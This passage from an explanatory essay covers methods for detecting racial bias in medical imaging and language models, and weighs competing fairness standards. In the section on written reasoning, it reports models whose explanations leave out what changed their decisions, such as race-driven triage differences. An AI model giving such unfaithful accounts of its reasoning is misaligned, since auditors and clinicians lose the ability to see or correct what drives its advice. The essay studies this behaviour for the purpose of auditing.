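6. Measure each network's unequal error and its accuracy at finding enlarged hearts, and leave out any network too inaccurate to be useful.
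7. Calculate the rank correlation between race encoding and unequal error. It is 1 if networks that encode more race always have more unequal errors, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

The correlation was 0.47 across 123 networks, much higher than chance would produce. Some of the networks also had more equal errors than the ordinary model and found enlarged hearts just as well. At least part of the ordinary model's unequal error therefore seems to depend on racial information that it didn't need for accuracy. This is much better evidence that a diagnostic model uses race than showing that race can be predicted from its features.

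Brown and colleagues checked the method on age, using models that detect fluid around the lungs. They removed some patients from the training data so that those with fluid were 11 years older on average than those without. The correlation between how strongly a model encoded age and how unequal its errors were rose from 0.22 to 0.67. When they matched the two groups by age instead, the correlation was no longer significant.

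The same experiment shows that encoding alone isn't enough to tell how much a model's performance varies with age. The researchers selected networks whose features all predicted a patient's age to within about nine years. Performance differed by 47% per decade of age among those trained on the skewed data, and by 1.6% among those trained on the matched data.

The method can also suggest that unequal errors have a cause other than a shortcut. A skin model was much worse at recognising acne in older patients and encoded age strongly, but varying how strongly it encoded age made no significant difference to the errors. Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main problem. I put less weight on this result than on the others, because the correlation was 0.18, not far below the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for fluid around the lungs. Whether a correlation of that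 size is statistically significant depends partly on how many networks the researchers train.

The test shows whether a shortcut is present but not how much harm it does, and it becomes unreliable if one group has few patients. A model would also pass if its use of race left the chosen error rates equal or made the model considerably more accurate, even though a patient might object to its use of race in either case.

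### Altered images and heat maps

Shortcut testing requires retraining a model many times, which a hospital usually can't do with a finished product it has bought. An evaluator can instead alter an image and see whether the model's answer changes. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues did this in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, using models that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. They used generative AI to redraw pictures of skin so that a model changed its answer, then asked dermatologists which medically meaningful features differed between the versions.

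*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023) reports that the models relied on pigment patterns that dermatologists also use, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the picture, which should not matter.

This kind of audit directly tests whether a model uses a feature, because changing the image changes the model's answer. But the generator may alter several things at once, and it can be hard to tell which mattered. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, expects the method to carry over easily to radiology. It may work for visible shortcuts, such as a marker in the corner of the film. Race is harder because doctors can describe only what they can see. A radiologist comparing two versions of an X-ray might see no difference, or might notice a harmless change that accompanied the important one.

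A clean counterfactual test would change only the racial signal in an X-ray. Researchers can't easily confirm that an edit has done this without knowing what that signal is.

Newer image generators produce more convincing pictures. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) describes one that adds lesions to an image of a healthy retina to make it look diseased, while keeping the patient's blood vessels in place. Experts judged the results realistic. Doctors can assess realistic pictures more easily, but they can still overlook the detail that changed the model's answer.

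Heat maps, a more familiar way to explain an image model, colour the regions that contributed most to its output. Gichoya and colleagues made them for the networks that predicted race, and no region consistently explained the predictions. When they covered the highlighted regions, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above, so the rest of the image still contained some information about race.

Even a clear heat map shows only where the influential pixels are. If the map for a pneumonia model highlights the lungs, the model may be responding to infected tissue, or to a texture in the same place that differs by race. A map that highlights the expected anatomy is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores race. If the racial signal is spread over the whole image, there is no particular region for the map to highlight.

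### Suppressing race information

Gichoya and colleagues doubted that developers could remove race from medical images, because models could still detect it after almost any change that left the images usable. Developers can instead train the diagnostic network to discard race from its features. In adversarial training, they train a second network to predict the patient's race from those features, and train the diagnostic network to make that prediction fail while still recognising disease.

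*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this and several other corrections in 3,456 models trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital. Models that encoded more about patients' age, sex or race generally had more unequal errors. In models that detected fluid around the lungs, the correlation for race was 0.71. This agrees with the results of shortcut testing, but some differences in the models' training settings could have affected both encoding and errors.

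The corrections worked on patients from the same hospital. Ordinary models missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between adults under 40 and those over 80. Some of the corrected models closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC.

Among models that decide whether an X-ray is clear, those with more equal error rates between races tended to have less equal calibration (correlation −0.64). Some conflict between the two is unavoidable, because an imperfect model generally can't equalise both when a disease is more common in one group.

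The gains also often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Although a model's AUC in Boston was a good guide to its AUC elsewhere, the equality of its errors in Boston was not a good guide to how equal they would be elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested this relationship for 16 combinations of finding and patient attribute. In five, models with more equal errors in Boston tended to have less equal errors elsewhere, and in another three the relationship was positive but weak.

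One model trained at Stanford wrongly labeled sick women and sick men there as healthy about equally often. On the Boston X-rays, this error became 3.9 percentage points more common for women but only 0.8 points more common for men.

Developers can't test a model at every hospital that might buy it, so Yang and colleagues looked for the best way to choose one using only local data. Models that encoded the least about patients' attributes had smaller gaps in error rates between patient groups at other sites than models chosen for having the smallest gaps locally. This is a reason to suppress racial information even when local error rates look equal. But the evidence on race is thin, because only two of the six X-ray collections record it. At most eight of the 42 comparisons behind this result involved race, all of them at Stanford, and the rest concerned age and sex.

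### Equal ranking and unequal false alarms

Yang and colleagues measured errors at one decision threshold for all patients. Error rates can differ at a shared threshold even if a model ranks patients equally well within every group, and in that case changing the threshold might help more than retraining the model. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models. The team trained a final layer on each of nine public image networks for each of 13 findings, and set each model's threshold to catch 80% of cases in a validation sample.

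| Difference between the highest and lowest racial group | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median difference in AUC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Models with a significant difference in false alarms | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |

The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have more missed cases, so fewer false alarms did not mean better care. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model raised a false alarm on 13% of Hispanic patients' X-rays and 28% of white patients'. It caught 50% of real findings in the Hispanic patients and 70% in the white patients. However, no single model showed a statistically significant difference in missed cases within either hospital.

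Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that developers who find a racial difference in errors should examine the threshold before the model. That is sensible advice for fixing the errors, but it leaves open how race affects the score. Suppose two groups have identical lungs, and a model that detects race adds 10 points to every score in group A. The order of patients within group A stays the same, so the AUC is equal in both groups. But if the threshold is 50, every healthy patient in group A who would have scored between 40 and 49 now gets a false alarm.

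The race factor in FRAX works similarly. It lowers every Black woman's risk by the same proportion, so their ranking by risk does not change. A hidden race term would therefore produce equal AUCs with unequal false alarms. The same pattern would appear if patients in group A more often had other illnesses that resemble the finding.

In 88 of the study's 117 models, the difference in false alarms remained significant when the researchers compared patients of similar age at the same hospital whose X-rays showed the same view. They also tried networks trained on equal numbers of images from each racial group, and one with random weights. The typical difference stayed between 9 and 10 false alarms per 100 X-rays. The difference therefore probably doesn't come from what a network learns about race before developers adapt it to a disease. But Glocker and colleagues could predict race even from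 random features, so the final layer may still have used race.

The evidence that the AUCs are equal is also weaker than it looks. In Boston, a difference had to reach about 0.08 to count as significant. When Lotfinia and colleagues degraded one group's scores to create a typical difference of 0.04, their test detected it only a quarter of the time.

They did not test any change of threshold. A separate threshold for each race would itself be a race adjustment, but thresholds can also depend on other factors. Lotter, whose work Lotfinia and colleagues cite, narrowed a racial gap in missed disease by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view.

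Comparing AUCs can also miss errors in the predicted risks. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, audited the leading models from a 2020 skin cancer competition, whose winner had an AUC of 0.949. They found that the models often overestimated risk and were poorly calibrated on new data. They could compare results for only the two lightest of the six standard skin types, because the 603 images from a New York cancer centre included too few patients with darker skin.

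## Language models that change advice with a patient's described race

Nobody can point to the part of an X-ray that lets an image model predict race. With a language model, by contrast, a tester can change the patient's stated race in a written case and compare the two answers. Language models can also explain their advice in ordinary English, but whether an explanation would show a doctor that the model used race depends on how closely it matches the way the model reached its answer.

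### How race-based medicine gets into a chatbot

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. For two decades, medical books and websites published the race-adjusted kidney formulas. That text remained after specialists withdrew the formulas in 2021, and this first stage of training includes no check on whether advice is still current. In a later stage, people grade the model's answers, which can correct mistakes that the graders recognise.

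A model can also learn from text that describes unequal care. Yang, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 projected higher costs and longer hospital stays for white patients (*Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, 2024). Like the care-management algorithm's predictions, these projections may match past spending but be a poor guide to need.

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) report that ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude all gave some race-based answers to questions about discredited racial claims. Four physicians wrote the nine questions, and each was put to each chatbot five times. When asked how to calculate kidney function, both OpenAI models sometimes brought in race although the question hadn't mentioned it. For lung capacity, race came up only if the question described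 a Black patient. All four chatbots repeated the false claim that Black and white people's skin differs in thickness, but all rejected the claim that white people have larger brains. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human grading may have corrected the more notorious falsehoods.

Some of the answers they counted as race-based were outdated rather than invented. GPT-4 wrote that normal lung values are 10–15% lower for Black people, which accurately describes the reference American specialists recommended until April 2023, a month before the test began. The claim about skin was never true, but a chatbot could correct the lung answer by looking up the new guideline.

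Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the nine questions on the models of late 2026. The closest test is in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4 and two models from 2024. The researchers generated 20,000 imaginary patients with a random age, sex, creatinine level and race (Black or white), and asked each model to estimate every patient's kidney function. They then fitted the standard kidney formula to the answers to find the race factor that best reproduced them.

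| Equation or model | Factor for Black patients |
|---|---|
| MDRD equation, 1999 | 1.212 |
| CKD-EPI equation, 2009 | 1.159 |
| CKD-EPI equation, 2021 | None |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

GPT-4's answers almost exactly reproduce the 2009 factor. Claude's factor is higher, which Han and colleagues suggest may be a sign of stronger racial bias. But it is close to the older equation's 1.212, so Claude may simply have learned that factor instead. Gemini's answers hardly varied with race. Apart from the effect of race, GPT-4's estimates were also too high, averaging 112 for patients who average 93 under the 2021 equation.

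### Changing the race in a written case

The simplest score for a counterfactual test on written cases is the flip rate, the share of cases in which changing the patient's described race changes the decision.

Language models generate text partly at random, so their decisions can also change when the case stays the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented cases repeatedly with identical wording. Their main model's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. If 10% of decisions change when a patient's described race changes, random variation could therefore account for all of them.

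The flip rate can also hide a real difference. Suppose a model recommends a treatment with probability p for the white version of a case and q for the Black version. The chance that one answer to each version will differ is:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)²

The part in square brackets is noise, the rate at which the model gives different answers when it sees the same version twice. Race contributes only the last term, which is small because it is squared. If p is 50% and q is 60%, noise alone gives a flip rate of 49%, and the ten-point difference in treatment raises it to just 50%.

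Counting the direction of the changes works better than measuring the flip rate alone. In 100 such pairs of answers, about 30 would recommend the treatment only for the Black version of the patient and 20 only for the white version, whereas noise alone would split them evenly. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend a test of direction, and warn that a flip rate no higher than the noise isn't evidence of fairness.

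### Exam questions with a race added

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added an opening phrase that described the patient as a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman, and compared each answer with the model's answer to the original question. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%.

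I wouldn't read much about race into the 20.3% figure. The study doesn't report how often models changed their answers when the question stayed the same, and 20.3% is within the range that Bellibatlu and colleagues found for noise alone, though in different models. The added phrase also described many patients as 45 years old, regardless of the rest of the question. One question about a 25-year-old woman with double vision began by describing a 45-year-old man. The model changed its answer when the man was white and kept it when he was Black. The paper's rates for individual models range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%, so they can't measure the same thing as the overall 20.3%.

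The study's other test measured whether models could identify which facts should change an answer. Each model had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different answer correct. In one question, a man weighing 50 kg needs 1,500 units of the blood thinner heparin, and a model correctly doubled his weight to make 3,000 units the right answer. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. One version of DeepSeek answered 81.6% of the exam questions correctly but succeeded in 10.0% of its attempts at this task.

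The target was the first other answer on the list, and a small change can't always make that answer correct, so some of the failures may come from the test's design. An automated judge decided whether the changes were plausible, without a clinician's review. Even so, the wide gap is a reason not to assume that a model that gives the right answer can also identify the facts that support it.

### Pain treatment

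Black patients in the United States get less treatment for pain than white patients, and an early test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 found racial differences in their pain advice too. The largest recent test is more reassuring. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) collected 58,080 responses in November 2026 from 17 models, some run with several settings. They used 50 cases written by a clinician and six of their own. Each case either stated that the patient was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or hinted at it only with a name.

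None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. On the clinician's cases, no group's average pain rating differed from the white men's by more than 0.17 points on a ten-point scale in any model. Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men when its reasoning mode was on. The evidence is less precise for opioids than for pain ratings, and differences of up to 16 percentage points remain possible in some models. The test mostly covered smaller or cheaper models, so it provides little evidence about the strongest ones available in late 2026.

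Models that treated races equally could still differ widely in the doses they chose. The same white man got the high opioid dose in 6% of one model's responses and 93% of another's. A model that gives nearly everyone the high dose can pass a test of racial consistency even if that dose is wrong.

The study also shows how easily a test can hide an effect of race or falsely suggest one. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain score, and two of the four models copied it every time, so race could not affect their ratings. In a later test that gave patients names, Google's Gemma 3 rated every other group's pain slightly above that of white men. Nearly all of the difference came from comparisons with one of the two white men, Greg Baker, rather than the other, Todd Walsh. If the researchers had used only one name for each group, they could have mistaken an effect of the name for an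 effect of race.

### Twenty teams in the emergency department

Some developers build medical systems in which several copies of a model discuss a case, hoping the copies will correct one another's mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether discussion also removes racial differences in the models' ratings. They took 120 real cases from an American emergency department and made versions of each that differed only in the patient's described race. The models rated each patient's urgency from 1 (immediate resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

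Each team had five copies of one model. The copies answered independently and then revised their answers in two rounds, after seeing some or all of the others' decisions. A final call to the model turned the five answers into one decision. With five models and four arrangements of who could see whose answers, there were 20 teams.

Each of the 20 teams gave more urgent triage, on average, when the case described the patient as Black rather than white. The gap ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 of a level. If every change were by one level, a gap of 0.05 would mean that a net five patients in 100 moved up a level.

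| Model | Independent answers more urgent for the Black / white version | Gap in the teams' final decisions | Average error against the hospital's triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 80 / 25 | 0.031–0.064 | 0.76–0.81 |
| Mistral | 127 / 26 | 0.019–0.069 | 0.92–0.97 |
| MedGemma | 93 / 24 | 0.039–0.058 | 0.75–0.81 |
| Phi-4 | 63 / 26 | 0.025–0.042 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Llama | 99 / 11 | 0.039–0.061 | 1.00–1.01 |

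The counts in the second column come from 1,440 pairs of answers for each model. Noise would have produced roughly equal numbers in each direction, so the imbalance is probably real. It also persisted when the researchers ran every team three times, with 57 of the 60 runs favouring the Black version and the other three showing no gap. But all the runs used the same 120 cases, so a few unusual cases could account for much of the gap, and the paper gives no confidence intervals that allow for this.

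Wang and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the model to ignore race when it made the final decision, or hiding the patient's race at that point, changed the gap by at most about 0.02, because the five copies had already produced their ratings. Warning every copy about bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams.

They recommend a team in which each copy of the model sees a different version of the patient. The team always considers the same set of versions, so its final decision doesn't depend on the patient's race. Leaving race out of the case has the same effect, is simpler, and was about as accurate in their comparison. They argue that the mixed team could also help when a case hints at race without stating it, but they don't report testing this.

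### When a different answer is a wrong answer

Wang and colleagues regard more urgent care for Black patients as a harm when it depends on the race label, since it uses scarce resources and can lead to needless tests. But their figures don't show that the Black version of a case got the wrong decision. For 60 of the cases, they could compare the teams' decisions with the hospital's own triage. All five models underrated urgency, relative to the hospital, more often than they overrated it. Rating the Black version as more urgent therefore brought it slightly closer than the white version to the hospital's decision in four of the five models.

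The hospital's triage is an imperfect standard. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an earlier audit of emergency triage, cites a study of matched cases in which African American patients were rated less urgent than white patients. If the hospital in Wang and colleagues' study had the same tendency, comparing models with its decisions would mean relying on flawed records, as the care-management algorithm did. A consistency test doesn't need such records, but it can't show which of two different decisions was right, or whether both were wrong.

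The triage audit, which changed the patient's gender, also shows why a clinical standard can't replace a consistency test. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the less urgent rating to the female version about twice as often as to the male version. Yet when Young and Matthews compared the model's ratings with hospital admissions, they found them almost equally well calibrated for women and men.

A changed answer is easier to judge when the correct diagnosis is known. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* compared models' accuracy between racial groups on cases with known diagnoses. GPT-5 showed no significant differences when given only text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a few, but across the three models four of 108 comparisons were significant, and about five would be expected by chance.

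Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so whether a model's answer counts as biased can depend on the graders. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, 26% of GPT-4o's answers to counterfactual questions counted as biased under the main rule, and 57% did when an objection from any one grader was enough.

Bellibatlu and colleagues propose that clinicians set a range of acceptable decisions for each case before the test. A change that moves the advice outside the range would then be a medical error, and a consistent shift in one direction within it would still be a sign of unequal treatment. So far, they have only had one geriatrician look at four draft ranges. Clinicians would also have to decide how large a difference matters. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, describing a dental patient as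 Hispanic raised GPT-5.4's stated confidence by a statistically significant amount, but only by about half a point out of 100.

A patient's race should sometimes change a model's answer. Uterine fibroids are more common among Black women, so a model might reasonably raise its estimate of the risk for a Black patient if it knows little else about her. But if a doctor asks whether the patient's notes contain evidence of fibroids, her race should not change the answer, because it adds nothing to what the notes say. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, treat such a change as an error, but they don't want to stop models from using race altogether.

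Even when race is relevant, the model has to give it the right weight. Manski's argument for using race assumes the risk estimates are correct, but language models often exaggerate them. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 imaginary cases of 18 diseases, and both models greatly overrepresented Black patients compared with US statistics. In *Uncovering bias and variability in how large language models attribute cardiovascular risk*, a model always rated non-white patients at higher risk of heart disease than white patients. Those ratings can't be right for every group, because the American risk equations for white patients already overestimate the risk of some Asian and Hispanic patients.

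### What the written reasoning leaves out

One of the 120 emergency cases was a 47-year-old man with a past cardiac arrest and a fever two days after a procedure. All five copies of Qwen3 assigned him level 3 when he was described as white. When he was described as Black, three assigned level 2 and two assigned level 3, but those two switched to level 2 after seeing the others' answers. The team unanimously chose level 3 for the white man and level 2 for the Black man.

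A doctor could defend either decision from the notes. The fever and the cardiac arrest support level 2, while the absence of chills, chest pain and breathlessness supports level 3. These facts are the same for both men, so a rationale based on them can be medically sound without showing how the model chose a level or why the men got different ones. The doctor sees only one patient and one rationale, so can't tell that the decision would have been different for a man of another race.

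Wang and colleagues checked whether the models' explanations mentioned race. They reran the test with Qwen3 and Mistral and had every copy give a written reason at each step. The final decisions differed between the Black and white versions in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

Some of the 62 differences were probably noise, and in those cases the explanations had no influence of race to mention. But if each difference was one level, the average gap implies that about 52 favoured the Black version and 10 the white version, so noise is unlikely to explain most of them. An auditor who searched the explanations for mentions of race would have found the wrong cases. Not counting a few that the models left blank, only 12 of the 23,021 explanations mentioned any demographic term, and none of the 12 came from a pair with different decisions.

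Ahsan and Wallace tested the connection by changing a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates this activity into thousands of features that each respond to particular kinds of text. In two versions of Google's Gemma 2, they looked for the features that best predicted whether a hospital note was about a Black or a white patient. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, but the best single feature in the larger model predicted it with an AUC of 0.72. That feature responded to the words "African American" and to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

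They then amplified this feature while each model read summaries of 500 patients' hospital stays, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Amplifying a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The models had to state the patient's race before answering, and with the first feature amplified they usually said the patient was Black. None of the reasons they then gave mentioned race. In one example, the smaller model cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

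This is good evidence that a written explanation can leave out what changed the answer. It is weaker evidence about race in particular, because the amplified feature also responds to signs of violence, which may be why amplifying it raised the predicted risk of belligerence. Amplifying a feature is also more drastic than anything in ordinary use, and both models are small by current standards.

Asking a model to reason step by step before it answers doesn't reliably help. In the triage audit that changed patients' gender, this instruction raised the flip rate in four of five models and lowered all five models' agreement with human triage.

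Switching off the feature associated with Black patients worked in simple tasks. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller Gemma model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%. Switching off the feature worked less well in more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from clinical notes.

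## Proposed tests for whether a feature is acceptable

Changing the patient's race in a written case can reveal that a model uses it, but an evaluator must then decide whether that use is acceptable. The same question arises for any accurate model that relies on a proxy feature. There are five main proposals: forbidding the protected attribute, requiring equal error rates or calibration, judging the model by what happens to patients, requiring a causal justification for each route by which the feature affects the prediction, or replacing the proxy once a more direct measurement exists. These proposals can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

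### A hospital model that uses postcode

An invented hospital sends nurses to visit patients who are likely to die or come back as an emergency within 30 days of going home. Its patients live in two areas. South is poorer than North, and most South patients are Black, while most North patients are white. The model uses an illness score, M, and the patient's postcode:

predicted risk (%) = 5 × M + 10 (if South)

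To keep the arithmetic short, every patient has an illness score of 1, 3 or 8, and the predictions are exactly right.

| Illness score | North patients | Risk in North | South patients | Risk in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 5% | 500 | 15% |
| 3 | 360 | 15% | 300 | 25% |
| 8 | 40 | 40% | 200 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 25% |

A nurse visits anyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more. The hospital doesn't know why patients from South do worse than equally ill patients from North, though South has few pharmacies and poor bus service.

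Without postcode, the best prediction for each illness score is the average across both areas, which is 9.5%, 19.5% or 48.3%. The 300 South patients with a score of 3 then fall just below the threshold and lose their visits, while nothing changes for anyone in North.

### Forbidding race

The simplest rule forbids race as an input. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, call this fairness under unawareness. The rule is easy to check in a published equation, and it avoids the stigma of a race term. The postcode model passes this test, although postcode carries much of the same information as race.

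A broader rule would also forbid proxies for race, but it is hard to decide where that rule should stop. South patients are sicker on average, so the illness score is also associated with race, and a model without it would be useless. The evaluator also has to know which inputs to suspect. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested an audit on synthetic patients whose data contained known proxies. The audit classified all 144 controlled cases correctly when given the correct list of proxies. With the wrong inputs listed as proxies, it found none of the 48 cases in which the model was at fault and gave no warning that it had failed.

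Hospitals still need to record race even if the model is forbidden to use it. Without that data, a hospital can compare the model's errors between racial groups only by guessing each patient's race from something like postcode.

### Equal error rates or calibration

Another approach is to examine the model's errors rather than its inputs. In the hypothetical hospital, a missed case is a patient who dies or returns without having had a visit, and a false alarm is a visit to someone who would have been fine.

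| | Missed cases, North | Missed cases, South | False alarms, North | False alarms, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With postcode | 84% | 30% | 3% | 43% |
| Without postcode | 84% | 60% | 3% | 13% |

The version with postcode is perfectly calibrated in both areas, but its error rates are very unequal. Dropping postcode makes the error rates more equal but spoils the calibration. It also means that 75 more South patients who will die or return get no visit, and it helps nobody in North. An evaluator who looked only at the gap in error rates would prefer the version that is worse for South, the poorer area.

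The hospital could miss the same share of cases in both areas, 30%, by keeping postcode and lowering the threshold in North to 15%. But a patient with a 15% risk would then get a visit in North and not in South.

No cleverer model could avoid this conflict entirely. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

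- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- Patients who will have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- Patients who won't have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

They proved that a model can meet all three only if the outcome is equally common in both groups or the model predicts perfectly. The reason takes only a little algebra. Suppose a share p of a group will have the outcome. Write x for the average score of the people who will have it, and y for the average score of those who won't. The average score for the whole group is p·x + (1 − p)·y, and calibration requires this to equal p:

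p = p·x + (1 − p)·y

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. As p goes from 0 to 1, both sides of the equation change in a straight line, the left from 0 to 1 and the right from y to x. Two different lines cross at most once, so groups with different values of p can both satisfy the equation only if the lines are identical, which requires perfect prediction (y = 0 and x = 1). In the invented hospital, where p is 10% in North and 25% in South, the calibrated model gives an average x of 16% in North and 32% in South.

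Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that approximate versions of the conditions conflict, so allowing small differences doesn't resolve the conflict. Roy and colleagues saw a similar tension in their synthetic data. Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced the gap in error rates in all 48 of their test runs, while recalibrating the scores within each group reduced it in only 19.

An evaluator therefore has to choose which condition matters for the decision. For a model that predicts returns to hospital, Roy and colleagues would prioritize missed cases, because a missed patient goes home without help while a false alarm mostly wastes a nurse's time. That is a good reason to count missed cases in each group, but a weaker reason to require equal rates, since the hospital can narrow the gap by missing more people in South.

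Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, similarly conclude that a model predicting as well as possible for every group will be calibrated but will generally have unequal error rates if the groups differ in health. They recommend also comparing patients who are alike in the ways that affect risk, as in the matched X-ray comparison, to see whether the gap in error rates comes from the mix of patients. This comparison can still mislead if the data leave out some patients for reasons related to both their group and their health.

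### Judging by patient outcomes

Pfohl and colleagues say that fairness depends on what people do with a model's predictions as well as on the model. On this view, the hospital should keep postcode if patients do better when the model uses it.

Suppose a visit prevents one in five of the deaths and returns that would otherwise happen. The 300 extra visits South gets from the use of postcode would then reach 75 people who were going to die or return, and would prevent 15 of those deaths or returns. This seems to be a good case for using postcode, and it fits Manski's argument for using any information that improves decisions.

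The model predicts risk, but the hospital needs to know how much a visit helps. If South patients return because they can't get their medicines, a nurse who brings no medicines may prevent few of those returns. The hospital could find out by randomly assigning patients to the two versions of the model and comparing deaths and returns in each area.

Few researchers have studied outcomes of this kind. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, an evidence review for the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, included 58 studies, but only 17 examined how algorithms affect disparities. The Council of Medical Specialty Societies' *Reconsidering Race in Clinical Algorithms*, a report on a June 2023 meeting, describes 12 studies that the review had found by then. Four showed that algorithms could improve equity, one found no effect, and seven showed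 that they could perpetuate inequity, some by including race and others by leaving it out. These mixed results support testing each algorithm separately.

An approval based on outcomes also covers only the use the hospital tested, so it would not cover, for example, surgeons using the same score to turn away risky patients.

### Justifying each route

The causal proposal concerns how race comes to affect a prediction. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) define discrimination as an effect of a sensitive attribute along causal paths that people consider unacceptable. Researchers now call the corresponding standard path-specific fairness.

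It starts with a diagram. For the invented hospital, the diagram has four boxes, labelled race, neighbourhood, illness and predicted risk. An arrow runs from race to neighbourhood, because housing discrimination affects where people live. One arrow runs from neighbourhood straight to predicted risk, because the model uses postcode. Another runs from neighbourhood to illness, because dirty air and scarce clinics make people sicker, and a last one runs from illness to predicted risk. Race therefore has two routes to the prediction:

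- the postcode route: race → neighbourhood → predicted risk
- the illness route: race → neighbourhood → illness → predicted risk

Someone then labels each route fair or unfair. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person's sensitive attribute been different along the unfair routes only. Write a for the person's actual race and a′ for the race used as a baseline. The average effect along the unfair routes is:

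effect = E[Y(a on unfair routes, a′ on all others)] − E[Y(a′ on all routes)]

Here Y is the prediction and E is an average. Path-specific fairness requires this effect to be zero, or close to it.

A worked example needs an equation for each arrow. Let N be 1 for a patient in South and 0 for one in North, and suppose, to keep things simple, that all Black patients live in South and all white patients in North. Write u for everything else that affects a patient's illness:

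M = 1 + 2N + u

Y = 5M + 10N

Denise is a Black patient with an illness score of 3, so her u is 0 and her predicted risk is 25%. The postcode route contributes 10 percentage points of this risk. The illness route contributes another 10, because it raises her illness score by 2 and each point of that score adds 5 percentage points of risk. The correction removes the risk added by any unfair route.

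| Routes labelled unfair | Denise's corrected risk | Does a nurse visit? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 × 3 + 10 = 25% | Yes |
| Postcode route | 5 × 3 = 15% | No |
| Illness route | 5 × 1 + 10 = 15% | No |
| Both | 5 × 1 = 5% | No |

The last row satisfies counterfactual fairness, an older and stricter standard that allows race no effect by any route.

The method keeps the information specific to each patient. Another South patient with an illness score of 8 has a u of 5, and if the illness route is unfair, the correction lowers the score to 6. Chiappa and Gillam present this as an improvement on Nabi and Shpitser's method, which averages over the affected inputs and so discards some information about the patient.

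Limiting one path through which race affects a prediction can reduce accuracy less than removing race from the model. Nabi and Shpitser tested this on data about whether defendants reoffended. Their model was right 67.8% of the time with no restriction, 64.0% without race, and 66.4% when they kept race but held its direct effect close to zero.

### Who labels the routes

We can't tell from the equations which row of Denise's table is right. One doctor might call the postcode route unfair because it means judging Denise by her neighbours, while another might call it fair because living far from a pharmacy is dangerous for her. The illness route looks fair if we ask how sick she is, but unfair if we ask why she is sick.

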